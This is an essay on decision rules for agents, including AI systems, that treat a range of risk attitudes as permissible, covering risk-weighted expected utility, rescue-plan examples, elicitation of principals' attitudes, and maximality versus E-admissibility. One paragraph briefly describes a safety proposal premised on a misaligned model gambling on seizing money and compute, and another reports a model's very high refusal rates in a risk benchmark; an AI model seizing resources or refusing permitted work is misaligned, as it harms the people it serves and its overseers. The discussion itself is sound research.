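# Decision rules for an agent that holds a set of permissible risk attitudes

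## Risk attitudes and why an agent might hold several

A risk attitude is the weight an agent gives to the worse and better outcomes of a choice, over and above their probabilities and values. Two people can agree on the value and probability of every outcome and still choose differently because one of them minds the bad possibilities more. Economists have measured these differences for decades, but philosophers disagree about whether they are rational to have.

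The disagreement becomes a practical problem when one party acts for another. A financial adviser, or an AI system that buys and books on someone's behalf, takes risks whose results fall on another person or organisation, the principal. Such an agent may have reason to treat a range of risk attitudes as acceptable, and this range is its permissible set. Attitudes in the set can rank the same options differently, and the agent then needs a rule for acting. Most of the available rules come from work on agents with several probability functions or several utility functions, so each rule needs checking before anyone applies it to risk attitudes.

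### Two reasons to prefer the sure thing

The orthodox theory of choice under risk is expected utility theory. Give each possible outcome of an option a utility, a number for how good it is, and multiply that number by the outcome's probability. The sum of these products is the option's expected utility, and a rational agent chooses an option with the highest sum:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The theory allows a good deal of caution. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, compares a certain £100 with a 50% chance of £300. The gamble has the higher expected value in money, £150, but someone can take the £100 without violating the theory. The first £100 may matter more to her than the next £200, an example of what economists call diminishing marginal utility. If her utility is the square root of the money, £100 is worth 10 to her and £300 about 17.3, so the gamble's expected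 utility is about 8.7.

Some recent work on AI safety tries to train this kind of caution into language models. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) aims for models that place steeply diminishing value on money and computing power, on the theory that a misaligned model of this sort would settle for a modest payment from humans rather than gamble on seizing far more. The target utility function is u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), with x in dollars. For an agent with this function, a coin flip between $100 and nothing has a certainty equivalent of about $38, which is the sure amount the agent values equally with the flip. The agent is cautious about dollars, but it still maximises expected utility in the orthodox way.

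An agent can also prefer the sure thing because she is cautious about value itself. Lara Buchak's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes two coffee drinkers who would each take one cup for certain over a coin flip between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup, so the second is worth nothing to her. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very valuable upside. Thoma calls this other drinker's caution "pure" risk aversion, and it is the kind that a risk attitude, as defined above, is meant to capture.

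We cannot tell the two drinkers apart from a single choice. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), who estimated certainty equivalents for a range of language models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, acknowledge that they did not try to separate a model's utility for the good from its attitude to risk. Patterns across several choices give us more information. The best known is the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. An expected utility maximiser has the first preference only if 0.11u($1m) is greater than 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0), and the second only if it is smaller, so no assignment of utilities can produce both preferences.

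A result of Matthew Rabin's, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also makes it hard to attribute all ordinary caution to the shape of the utility function. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor she was. This is only mild caution, but if diminishing marginal utility fully explains it, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

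### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's own proposal, from her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, keeps utilities and probabilities as they are and adds a third ingredient. This is the risk function r, which turns probabilities into decision weights, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. To value a gamble, put its possible utilities in order from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ. Let Pⱼ be the probability of getting at least uⱼ. Then the risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, is

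REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

A gamble's value is the utility of its worst outcome, which is the least the agent can get, plus each further increase in utility, weighted by r applied to the probability of reaching at least that level of utility.

The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* describes a gamble that yields a utility of 3 with probability 0.3, 5 with probability 0.3, and 6 with probability 0.4. The chance of getting at least 5 is 0.7, and the chance of getting 6 is 0.4. With r(p) = p, the formula gives 3 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.8, which is the expected utility. With r(p) = p², it gives 3 + 0.49 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 = 4.14. The minimum of 3 counts in full in both cases, and the cautious attitude reduces only the weight on the gains above it. A concave risk function represents a taste for risk. For example, r(p) = √p gives about 5.31.

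Expected utility theory is therefore the case of Buchak's rule where r is a straight line. Other risk functions fit choices that expected utility cannot, such as the common preferences in the Allais gambles. Suppose r(p) = p² and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. In the first pair, a sure $1 million is worth 1, while a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing is worth 0.9901. In the second pair, a 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and an 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121, so the rule favors the sure $1 million in the first pair and the chance of $5 million in the second, as people commonly do.

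The rule also distinguishes between gambles that expected utility ranks equally. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two coin flips. One pays 10 or costs 1; the other pays 1,000,010 or costs 1,000,001. The payoffs are in utility, so they already account for diminishing returns, and both flips have an expected utility of 4.5. With r(p) = p², the small flip is worth 1.75 and the large one about −500,000. A theory that says it is irrational to care about the difference between these flips needs some defending, even if one disputes the exact figures.

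### The orthodox reply

Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs both argue that only expected utility maximisers are rational, and Buchak answers them in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. One argument for their view, set out in the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), is that anyone who departs from expected utility has preferences that don't match her own estimates of what her acts are worth. If her best estimate of the value of the gamble above is 4.8, she has no reason to swap it for a sure 4.5. A second argument is that the orthodox theory can accommodate the cautious chooser if the outcomes are described properly. Ending up with nothing after passing up a sure million is worse than merely ending up with nothing, because it brings regret. Once the regret is counted as part of the outcome, the Allais preferences no longer conflict with expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia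 of Philosophy records two worries about this move. If any difference in how a person feels about her options can count as a difference in outcome, almost any pattern of choice will satisfy the theory. The agent also has to rank impossible outcomes, such as regretting that she passed up a sure thing when none was on offer.

The two halves of the reply have different consequences for an agent with a set of permissible risk attitudes. If rationality requires neutrality about value, the set has only one member and there is nothing left to decide. If caution belongs in the description of outcomes, people who differ in caution will assign different utilities to those outcomes. The agent then has a set of utility functions instead of a set of risk functions, and these still rank its options in conflicting orders. So only the strict requirement of neutrality removes the problem, and that requirement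 fits poorly with the rest of orthodox theory. *Risky Business*, an article on permissible risk attitudes, points out that orthodox theory is remarkably lenient about what people value, requiring little more than coherence.

### Risk neutrality by design

Thoma objects that designers of artificial agents have taken a side in this dispute, mostly without saying so. On the standard approach, a designer writes an objective function, which scores outcomes by how well they meet the agent's goals, and then programs or trains the agent to maximise the expected score. She quotes the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a rational agent picks an action that "is expected to maximize its performance measure". Because the score is supposed to measure goal satisfaction itself, maximising its expectation rules out pure risk aversion.

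The complaint depends on what "utility" means. Many economists take a utility function to be any set of numbers that represents a person's preferences, so an expected utility maximiser can be as cautious about value as she likes, because the numbers can reflect her caution. Thoma grants this in a note, but argues that engineers build objective functions by asking how good each outcome is, and account for risk only by taking the expectation.

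OpenAI's newer language models have moved towards risk neutrality, even though nobody gives them an objective function for each choice. Mikaelson and colleagues offered the company's models a 50% chance of 20 tokens against various sure amounts. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, and they count the last figure as perfect neutrality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk averse, and Opus 5.5 more so again, with very high rates of refusal, so scale does not inevitably lead to neutrality. These tests used only even odds, so they are weak evidence of how a model treats a small chance of disaster.

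Thoma uses an example to show that risk neutrality is not obviously right. An artificial rescue coordination centre has one team and must send it to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Every life counts equally, so the value of the outcome is proportional to the number saved, and diminishing marginal utility cannot explain a preference for the first accident. A risk-neutral centre must send the team to the second, where the expected number saved is 1.5. Thoma thinks that many people, given time to deliberate, would send it to the first, and that they would be neither irrational nor immoral. For readers who are not persuaded, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34%. The expected number saved is then 1.02, so a risk-neutral centre must still give up the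 certain rescue.

Consider an agent with a risk function of the form r(p) = pᵏ, where k = 1 is neutral and a higher k is more cautious. The agent prefers the certain rescue to the 50% chance once k exceeds about 1.58. It prefers the certain rescue to the 34% chance once k exceeds about 1.02, which is barely more cautious than neutral. The second version is therefore a much stronger case against strict neutrality.

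Thoma's other example does less well by this measure. A self-driving car can stay in lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. She expects many people to stay in lane to rule out two deaths. But on the same family of risk functions, the car should change lanes until k reaches about 480. Moderate caution would favor staying in lane only if the risk function had a very different shape, very steep close to certainty. Perhaps the intuition is about something other than risk, such as a reluctance to swerve into someone.

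She concludes from cases like these that there is "rational and moral leeway on degrees of risk aversion", and so room for reasonable disagreement. Her evidence is intuition about examples rather than a survey. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that laboratory experiments and observed economic behaviour both suggest that most people are at least somewhat risk averse in most situations. This shows that risk aversion is common, but not that it is permissible. Still, anyone who insists on risk neutrality has to say that nearly everybody makes a mistake, even in the 34% rescue, where it is very hard to say what the mistake would be. Her leeway claim is about choices taken one at a time, and it seems right for those. She argues that a designer who settles a great many similar choices at once should be risk neutral.

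### Three rescue plans

Suppose a rescue agent accepts the leeway claim and treats every attitude r(p) = pᵏ with k between 1 and 2 as permissible. The limits on k are stipulated. The agent must choose one of three plans, and value is again linear in lives. Safe saves 10 people for certain. Middle saves either 20 or 4, each with a probability of 50%. Risky saves either 28 or nobody, also with a probability of 50% each.

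When a plan has two equally likely outcomes, its REU is the worse outcome plus 0.5ᵏ times the gap between the two. Middle is worth 4 + 16 × 0.5ᵏ, Risky is worth 28 × 0.5ᵏ, and Safe is worth 10 under every risk attitude.

| k | Weight on the better half (0.5ᵏ) | Safe | Middle | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 10 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| 1.25 | 0.420 | 10 | 10.7 | 11.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.354 | 10 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
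| 1.75 | 0.297 | 10 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 10 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Since utility here is the number of lives saved, each entry is also a certainty equivalent. At k = 2, Risky is worth the same as saving 7 people for certain.

Two options are unranked when some attitudes in the permissible set favour one and some favour the other. All three pairs of plans are unranked, because their order reverses between k = 1 and k = 2. At k = 1, Risky scores 14, Middle 12 and Safe 10. At k = 2, Safe scores 10, Middle 8 and Risky 7. Middle and Safe change places at a k of about 1.415, Risky and Safe at about 1.485, and Risky and Middle at about 1.585.

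Being unranked differs from being tied. If two options were tied, a small improvement to one would make it better than the other. But if Safe saved 11 people instead of 10, it would still be worse than both other plans at k = 1 and better than both at k = 2.

### What the set stands for

An agent could hold the same set of risk functions for different reasons, and which decision rule is sensible depends on the reason.

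The list might represent leeway, meaning that every attitude from k = 1 to k = 2 is permissible and there is no further fact about which is correct, for the agent or for its principal. This reading is the most direct use of Thoma's claim.

The set might instead record the agent's ignorance: the principal has a single risk attitude, which the agent ought to follow but does not know. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with two diners, Nate and Kate, who agree about how much better one restaurant is than another and that the chance of getting a table there is 50%. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the other restaurant. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would not know what to do for either of them. If the assistant is a proxy, meant to stand in for its user, there is a right choice for Kate, but the assistant does not know what it is.

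The set might instead represent disagreement among the people the agent acts for, each of whom has a definite risk attitude. A town's rescue service is in this position if some residents would want it to choose Risky and others Safe.

The literature on sets of probabilities contains a similar ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens the probability functions in a set to the opinions of committee members whom the agent consults. It also reports Susanna Rinard's interpretation, on which one member has the true function but it is indeterminate which member that is. Applied to risk attitudes, her view falls somewhere between leeway and ignorance, because one attitude is in a sense right but no amount of inquiry would identify it.

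Suppose for simplicity that k can only be 1 or 2. To a neutral principal, Safe is 4 lives worse than the best plan (10 against 14) and Middle is 2 worse. To a cautious principal, Risky is 3 lives worse than the best plan (7 against 10) and Middle is again 2 worse.

On the ignorance reading there is one principal, and the agent can estimate the probability that she is cautious. Safe has the smallest expected shortfall if that probability is above 4/7, and Risky does if it is below. Middle never has the smallest. These comparisons assume that a shortfall of one life means the same on both attitudes, which is disputable. The agent also has reason to ask the principal which attitude she holds, because she has an answer.

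If the different attitudes instead reflect disagreement between a neutral resident and a cautious one, Middle looks much better. It is neither resident's first choice, but each loses 2 under it, while one loses 4 under Safe and the other loses 3 under Risky. Someone who cares about sharing the burden fairly could well choose Middle. Further research into the residents' attitudes would not help, because the agent already knows them.

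With leeway, there is no hidden attitude to assign a probability to, and the agent isn't overriding anyone else's attitude. The agent acts on a permissible attitude whether it picks Risky or Safe, so it is natural to look for a rule that allows more than one option, and much less natural to object that the agent chose wrongly.

A rule defended on one reading may therefore lose its support on another. Thoma mentions a principle, which she credits to Buchak, that an agent choosing for others should use the most risk averse of the reasonable attitudes. She offers it for the case where the agent doesn't know the other person's attitude, and it would need a new argument in a town where risk-neutral residents have stated their attitude. In practice, several readings can also apply at once. A company that sells one rescue planner to forty towns has customers with different risk attitudes, knows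 little about most of them, and may think that each town is entitled to any attitude within limits.

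## How the set of permissible attitudes is fixed

The rescue agent's permissible set runs from k = 1 to k = 2 only because the example stipulates those limits. The designer of a real agent needs a basis for setting them. She can judge which attitudes are reasonable and exclude those that are unreasonably reckless or timid. Or she can rely on evidence about the principal and keep every attitude that fits what the agent knows about the principal.

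The second method suits what Clatterbuck and colleagues call a proxy, since its developer mostly needs data about the user it stands in for. The developer of what they call an off-the-shelf tool instead sets or tightly constrains its risk attitudes, so she needs a view about which attitudes are acceptable. A developer also has a selfish reason to form such a view, since a reckless product can expose her to legal, reputational and moral liability. Many agents will need both methods, because some users have attitudes that no developer should be willing to act on.

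### How extreme an attitude can be

One way to judge a limit on k is to work out which choices it would permit. Suppose the agent can save 10 people for certain or take an even chance of saving some larger number and otherwise nobody. With r(p) = pᵏ, it gambles only if the larger number exceeds 10 × 2ᵏ. That threshold is 20 people for a risk-neutral agent (k = 1), 40 at k = 2, 320 at k = 5 and 10,240 at k = 10. Hardly anyone would give up an even chance of saving 10,000 people to be sure of saving 10, so k = 10 looks too risk-averse to be permissible. But the threshold rises smoothly with k, and there is no obvious place to set the limit.

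Formal decision theory gives only limited help in fixing the set. Buchak requires a risk function to be continuous and strictly increasing, and pᵏ meets both conditions for every positive k. The function must be strictly increasing because any improvement to a possible outcome should count in a gamble's favour, though not necessarily in proportion to its probability. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, keeps this rationale but considers dropping the requirement that decision weights run from 0 to 1. Moving them to another finite interval changes no preferences, but letting them run to infinity produces new attitudes, including some of unlimited caution.

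REU can also be written as a weighted sum of utilities, where each outcome's weight is r of the probability of doing at least that well, minus r of the probability of doing better. For the Middle plan at k = 2, the good outcome of 20 gets a weight of 0.25 and the bad outcome of 4 gets the remaining 0.75, which gives 8, as before. The worst outcome's weight is always r(1) minus r of a probability below 1. One of Easwaran's functions is −log(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the worst outcome gets infinite weight.

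An agent with this function always prefers the gamble with the better worst outcome, a pattern Easwaran calls the maximin property. It would choose Safe, which saves 10 people, over a plan with a 99% chance of saving 1,000 and a 1% chance of saving 9. An agent with r(p) = pᵏ would make the same choice only if k exceeded about 686.

Even this attitude is less crude than the classic maximin rule, which considers only the worst outcome. If two plans might each save nobody, classic maximin ranks them equally, even if one might otherwise save 28 people and the other 28,000 with the same probability. Easwaran's agent compares the remaining outcomes when the worst ones match, so it picks the plan that might save 28,000. It therefore respects stochastic dominance, which means it prefers one gamble to another if the first offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better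 chance of reaching some level. Agents with infinite weights can also differ in caution. Easwaran compares an even chance of 2 or 0 with a gamble that pays 2, x or 0 with equal probability. A neutral agent is indifferent when x is 1, an agent with the logarithmic function when x is about 0.83, and an agent with a function built from the tangent when x is about 0.73.

The same construction works for recklessness. If the best outcome has infinite weight, the agent would rather take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 11 people, with nobody saved otherwise, than save 10 for certain.

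Easwaran's result concerns what Buchak's framework can accommodate, and he doesn't claim that any of these attitudes is reasonable. The result also shows where someone might try to limit the permissible attitudes. Infinite weights violate two of Buchak's axioms, which are meant to prevent any outcome from having infinite weight, so a theorist who accepts those axioms has a principled reason to exclude the maximin property. But this limit has little practical use, because k = 686 satisfies the axioms. Easwaran observes that, for any one comparison between finite gambles, a risk function with large finite weights yields the same preference as the infinite one, and for the same reason.

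Intuitions about cases can exclude k = 10, and Thoma's rescue examples support admitting some attitudes above 1, but neither helps much in deciding whether the limit should be 2.3 or 2.4. The best defence of a sharp limit is probably practical. A speed limit of 70 can be justified even if driving at 71 isn't reckless, because drivers and police need a number and 70 is somewhere in the grey area. A designer could defend k = 2 in the same way, provided that few choices depend on exactly where the limit falls. In the three-plan example, she could put the upper limit anywhere above 1.585 and every pair of plans would still be unranked. A conventional limit is harder to defend if the agent always acts on the most cautious attitude in its set, since the limit then determines how it values every gamble.

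### Narrowing the set with answers

The evidential method starts with a wide set and removes attitudes that conflict with the principal's choices. Suppose she chooses a sure 10 over a gamble with a 50% chance of 24 and otherwise nothing. Then 24 × 0.5ᵏ must be less than 10, so k is above about 1.263. She also chooses a 50% chance of 32 over a sure 10, so 32 × 0.5ᵏ is more than 10 and k is below about 1.678. These two choices remove more than half of the original set.

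Armbruster and Delage develop a general version of this procedure in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*. The decision maker's utility function is unknown, and they keep every function that meets a list of conditions. Some conditions concern the function's general shape, such as risk aversion. Others come from comparisons between lotteries. If she prefers lottery A to lottery B, they keep only functions that give A at least as high an expected utility as B. Because the probabilities are known, each comparison gives a linear inequality in the unknown utilities, and a computer can handle a great many of these at once. Armbruster and Delage then optimise for the worst case over the remaining functions, which is a separate decision from how to fix the set.

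The procedure carries over to risk functions if the utilities are known. REU is linear in the decision weights, so turning down a 0.5 chance of 24 in favor of a sure 10 implies that r(0.5) is below 10/24, or about 0.417, and accepting a 0.5 chance of 32 implies that it is above 10/32, or 0.3125. If the utilities and the weights are both unknown, the constraints contain their products and are no longer linear.

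The range of permissible attitudes can depend heavily on whether the agent assumes that the principal's risk function has the form pᵏ. Take a plan with a 99% chance of saving 100 people and a 1% chance of saving nobody. Under that assumption, her two answers imply that the plan is as good as saving between 98.3 and 98.7 people for certain. If the agent assumes only that her risk function is convex, as a cautious one is, the same answers allow any value between about 61.9 and 98.8. The range widens because her choices at even odds reveal very little about how she weighs a 1% chance of disaster. A designer who cares about such small risks should ask the principal about them directly.

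### How far to trust the answers

The discussion so far has assumed that the principal's answers are correct. The third paper in Clatterbuck and colleagues' report reviews the methods economists use to elicit risk attitudes, and its conclusions are discouraging.

A common method is the multiple price list, in which a person makes a series of choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. In Holt and Laury's version, which the review reproduces, the safer gamble pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier gamble at the fifth row. If value is linear in these small sums, someone who switches at the sixth row has a k between about 1.16 and 1.57. One completed list can therefore narrow the set about as much as the two rescue answers. Across Holt and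 Laury's conditions, 56–81% of participants were risk averse, 13–29% were neutral and 6–15% were risk seeking. An agent whose initial set contains only k between 1 and 2 would therefore exclude a risk-seeking principal's attitude before asking her anything.

Holt and Laury also found that people were more risk averse when choosing for real money than in hypothetical choices. Raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the payoffs were real. Relying on hypothetical answers is therefore worse than random error, because it shifts the set in one direction. Suppose a principal's real attitude is k = 1.8, but she says she would take an even chance of 32 over a sure 10. The agent concludes that k is below 1.678. Under every attitude left in the set, an even chance of 33 is then better than the sure 10, but she would in fact refuse it. Since people tend to underestimate their own caution,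 a designer should trust a hypothetical refusal more than a hypothetical acceptance.

The methods also give different results. People behave differently when they choose between gambles than when they price them, and differently again when they buy than when they sell. Holt and Laury's later survey of the literature, which Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, found that even the order of participants from most to least risk averse changes with the method. A designer therefore can't correct for the differences with a uniform adjustment, as would be possible if one method simply made everybody look more cautious than another.

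General questions do better. In a representative survey of about 22,000 Germans, Dohmen and colleagues found that asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their overall tendencies. Self-reported traffic offences, smoking and choice of occupation also predicted risk-taking, including in experiments with real payoffs. Attitudes in different areas of life, such as health, driving and finance, correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor accounted for about 60% of the variation between people. Risk attitudes therefore still depend a good deal on the area, so a set drawn from someone's investment decisions may not fit her medical ones.

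Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend relying on actual behaviour and general self-reports rather than hypothetical gambles. This advice is sensible, but it makes constraint-based narrowing harder. A choice between two gambles yields an inequality, whereas a self-report such as "I don't much like taking risks" only places someone roughly in relation to other people, and someone still has to decide which values of k it excludes.

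Unreliable answers can also eliminate every attitude. If a principal accepts an even chance of 24 over a sure 10 on Monday, k must be below 1.263. If she refuses an even chance of 28 over the same sure 10 on Tuesday, k must be above 1.485. No k fits both answers. The agent could treat one answer as a mistake, but the principal may instead have no exact attitude.

### Principals who are not sure themselves

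Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, tested this possibility by asking people to compare lotteries with sure amounts of money that rose in steps of 50p. For each amount, participants could say that they definitely preferred the lottery, that they definitely preferred the money, or that they didn't know. The experiment used 33 lotteries, and the analysis covered 79 people. On average, 87% of those who saw a lottery reported being unsure over a range of amounts. For a 60% chance of £30, the average range was £7.15 wide. Repetition and experience produced no systematic change, so the uncertainty was not just due to unfamiliarity with the task.

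Nobody earned anything by reporting a range accurately, so participants may have reported ranges just to be obliging. *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023) avoids this problem by using real money. Its participants also compared a lottery with a list of sure amounts, but in each row they could choose a probability of receiving one or the other. The experimenters paid out on one question picked at random, so these probabilities could affect what people received. Of the 148 students in the analysis, 72% randomised over a range of amounts when the lottery was an even chance of $20 or nothing. Their ranges ran on average from $5.30 to $11.90. If value is linear in dollars, those endpoints correspond to k of about 1.92 and 0.75. The stipulated set from 1 to 2 is therefore about as wide as the typical uncertainty among students who randomised, although many of their ranges extended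 into risk seeking.

Randomising doesn't prove that someone's attitude is incomplete. Some people might have definite preferences and like mixtures, and others might want to avoid responsibility for a bad result. But a single cautious risk function cannot explain the behaviour because, as Agranov and Ortoleva note, someone who weights probabilities pessimistically throughout never gains by mixing two options. The size of the range also depends on what counts as randomising. If both options must have at least a 40% chance, only 53% of the students showed a range, which ran on average from $8.30 to $10.90.

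When the same students had to choose outright, most of their choices fell inside their ranges. So a person with no definite preference can still give a definite answer to an ordinary choice question. An agent that treats each answer as a strict constraint will end up with a set narrower than the principal's own uncertainty. If the agent is meant to represent her attitude faithfully, it should not narrow the set beyond that uncertainty, however many questions she answers.

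People usually demand more to sell a gamble than they would pay to buy it. Lewandowski, Woźny and Jakubczyk (2026), in *Loss aversion or preference imprecision?*, report an experiment designed to measure how much of this gap comes from a special dislike of losses and how much from uncertainty about what the gamble is worth. Only the part that comes from uncertainty is evidence of how wide the set of permissible attitudes should be.

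### Measuring the width

*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø 2022) measures how unsettled someone's risk attitudes are. For a given lottery, the measure is the difference between the highest and lowest sure amounts that she neither prefers to the lottery nor ranks below it. It is zero for someone with a single attitude. For the stipulated set, the Risky plan is worth 14 lives at k = 1 and 7 at k = 2, so its measure is 7, while Middle's is 4. If people randomise because their preferences are incomplete, Agranov and Ortoleva's average range of $6.60 is the same measure for an even chance of $20.

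The definition requires only a strict preference relation with a few ordinary properties, so it applies to sets of risk functions as well as sets of utility functions. It is also more informative than the spread of k. A set with k from 1 to 1.5 has the same spread as one with k from 1.5 to 2, but Risky's measure is about 4.1 for the first, more neutral set and 2.9 for the second, more cautious one.

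The theory's result about small stakes transfers less well to sets of risk functions. In a 2020 version of *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø show that when an agent with several utility functions faces a lottery with small stakes, the measure is approximately half the lottery's variance times the largest difference in risk aversion between those functions, where risk aversion is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −u″/u′. Halving the gap between the outcomes cuts the variance to a quarter, so disagreement about small gambles shrinks quickly. It shrinks more slowly with a set of risk functions. For an even chance of two outcomes and k between 1 and 2, the measure is always a quarter of the gap between them, so halving the gap only halves the disagreement. An agent with several risk functions will therefore be unable to rank even trivial gambles against sums near their expected value,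 while an agent with several utility functions can treat these comparisons as nearly settled.

Karni and Vierø also compare people directly. One person's risk attitudes are more incomplete than another's if, for every lottery, she is undecided about every sure amount that the other is undecided about. They apply the idea to an investor who divides her money between two securities, each of which pays a dollar in one of two possible states. If her beliefs and risk attitudes are both more incomplete, there are more portfolios she might choose, and prices can move further before she has a decisive reason to change the one she holds.

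The rescue agent's two possible sets differ in the same direction:

| Permissible set | Prizes at 50% that are unranked against a sure 10 | Sure equivalents of Middle | Sure equivalents of Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| k from 1 to 2 | between 20 and 40 | 8 to 12 | 7 to 14 |
| k from 1.263 to 1.678 | between 24 and 32 | 9 to 10.7 | 8.75 to 11.7 |

With the wide set, every 50% chance of saving between 20 and 40 people is unranked against saving 10 for certain. The principal's answers narrow this range to between 24 and 32, and they reduce the measure for Risky from 7 to about 2.9. But the narrower set still contains every value of k at which the ranking of two plans reverses, so Safe, Middle and Risky are as unranked as before. Asking her about a 50% chance of saving 28 would have settled which plan ranks first. If she chose a sure 10 instead, Safe would rank first under every remaining attitude,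 and if she chose the gamble, Risky would. That question is the choice between Risky and Safe, so an agent that cannot ask it still needs a rule for options that its set leaves unranked.

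## Rules that leave several options open: maximality and E-admissibility

An agent whose permissible set leaves its options unranked can still rule some of them out. Maximality and E-admissibility each forbid the options that fail a test and let the agent choose freely among the rest. The two tests look almost the same, but the rescue agent may choose Middle under maximality and not under E-admissibility.

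### The two tests

*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock 2020) defines both rules for sets of probability functions. The definitions carry over to risk attitudes if REU replaces expected utility. Let R be the permissible set of risk functions and A the set of available options.

Maximality permits a if, for every b in A, there is an r in R with REUᵣ(a) ≥ REUᵣ(b).

E-admissibility permits a if there is an r in R with REUᵣ(a) ≥ REUᵣ(b) for every b in A.

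Maximality and E-admissibility differ only in that maximality lets an option match each rival on a different risk function, while E-admissibility requires it to match all its rivals on the same one. Maximality therefore permits every option that E-admissibility permits. The two rules give the same result if there are only two options or only one risk function in the set.

In the rescue example, the set contains every r(p) = pᵏ with k from 1 to 2. Safe saves 10 people, Middle has even chances of saving 20 or 4, and Risky has even chances of saving 28 or nobody. Middle beats Safe when k is below about 1.415, and it beats Risky when k is above about 1.585. Neither Safe nor Risky beats Middle for every k in the range, so maximality permits Middle. Maximality also permits Risky, which ranks first at k = 1, and Safe, which ranks first at k = 2.

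E-admissibility permits Safe and Risky for the same reason, but it forbids Middle, because no k is both below 1.415 and above 1.585. Middle comes closest to ranking first when k is about 1.485, where it is worth 9.7 and the other two plans are each worth 10.

The two rules give different verdicts on Middle only while the set covers the whole range from 1.415 to 1.585. If the principal's answers showed that k was above 1.415, Safe would beat Middle on every remaining attitude, and if they showed that k was below 1.585, Risky would. In either case maximality would also forbid Middle. The answers in the previous section left k between 1.263 and 1.678, so they establish neither bound.

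*Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) discusses interval dominance, a rule that compares the range of values the set gives each option. It forbids an option only if its highest value is below some other option's lowest value. This is too lenient to be the final test. For example, every attitude values a plan with an even chance of saving 19 people or 3 at exactly one life less than Middle, but the plan's values run from 7 to 11 and Middle's run from 8 to 12. The ranges overlap, so interval dominance permits the worse plan. The rule is useful as a quick first filter, because anything it forbids also fails maximality and E-admissibility. With 100 options, it requires calculating 200 highest or lowest values, while maximality requires 9,900 pairwise comparisons.

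Under both main rules, a tie under one attitude can be enough to make an option permissible. Suppose the agent must choose between Middle and a plan with an even chance of saving 24 people or nobody. The plan is worth 12 at k = 1, the same as Middle, and less than Middle at every higher k. Both rules permit it because of that tie. A designer could reasonably tighten the rules to forbid an option if some alternative is at least as good under every attitude and better under at least one. The stricter rules give the same results for Safe, Middle and Risky.

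### Why an agent might go by unanimity

Under maximality, one option counts as better than another only if it ranks higher under every attitude in the set. Fabio Maccheroni proved that this way of comparing options follows from fairly simple assumptions about an agent that can't rank all its options.

The theorem builds on Yaari's *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (1987). Yaari's theory transforms probabilities and leaves sums of money unchanged, the reverse of expected utility theory, so its formula is REU with money in place of utility. Its distinctive axiom, as summarized by the Experimental Economics Center (2006), concerns averages of payoffs. Suppose one coin determines the results of both Middle and Risky, with heads giving the better result in each case. Someone who prefers Middle to Risky must still do so when we average every payoff with Safe's 10, so she must prefer an even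 chance of 15 or 7 to an even chance of 19 or 5. The corresponding axiom in expected utility theory mixes probabilities instead of payoffs, and the usual Allais preferences violate it.

Maccheroni (2004), in *Yaari's dual theory without the completeness axiom*, drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of options. According to the summary in *Incomplete Variational Preferences* (Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin 2017), he keeps the averaging axiom only for comonotonic prospects, meaning that no change of circumstances makes one better and another worse. It follows that there is a set of probability transformations, or risk functions, and the agent prefers one prospect to another exactly when the first has the higher value on every transformation in the set. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, prove the parallel result that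 if an agent satisfies the other standard axioms of expected utility, its preferences correspond to unanimity over a set of utility functions.

Maccheroni's theorem applies directly to the rescue agent because value in the rescue case is linear in lives. In other cases, we would have to average utilities instead of money or lives, so we would first need to know the utilities.

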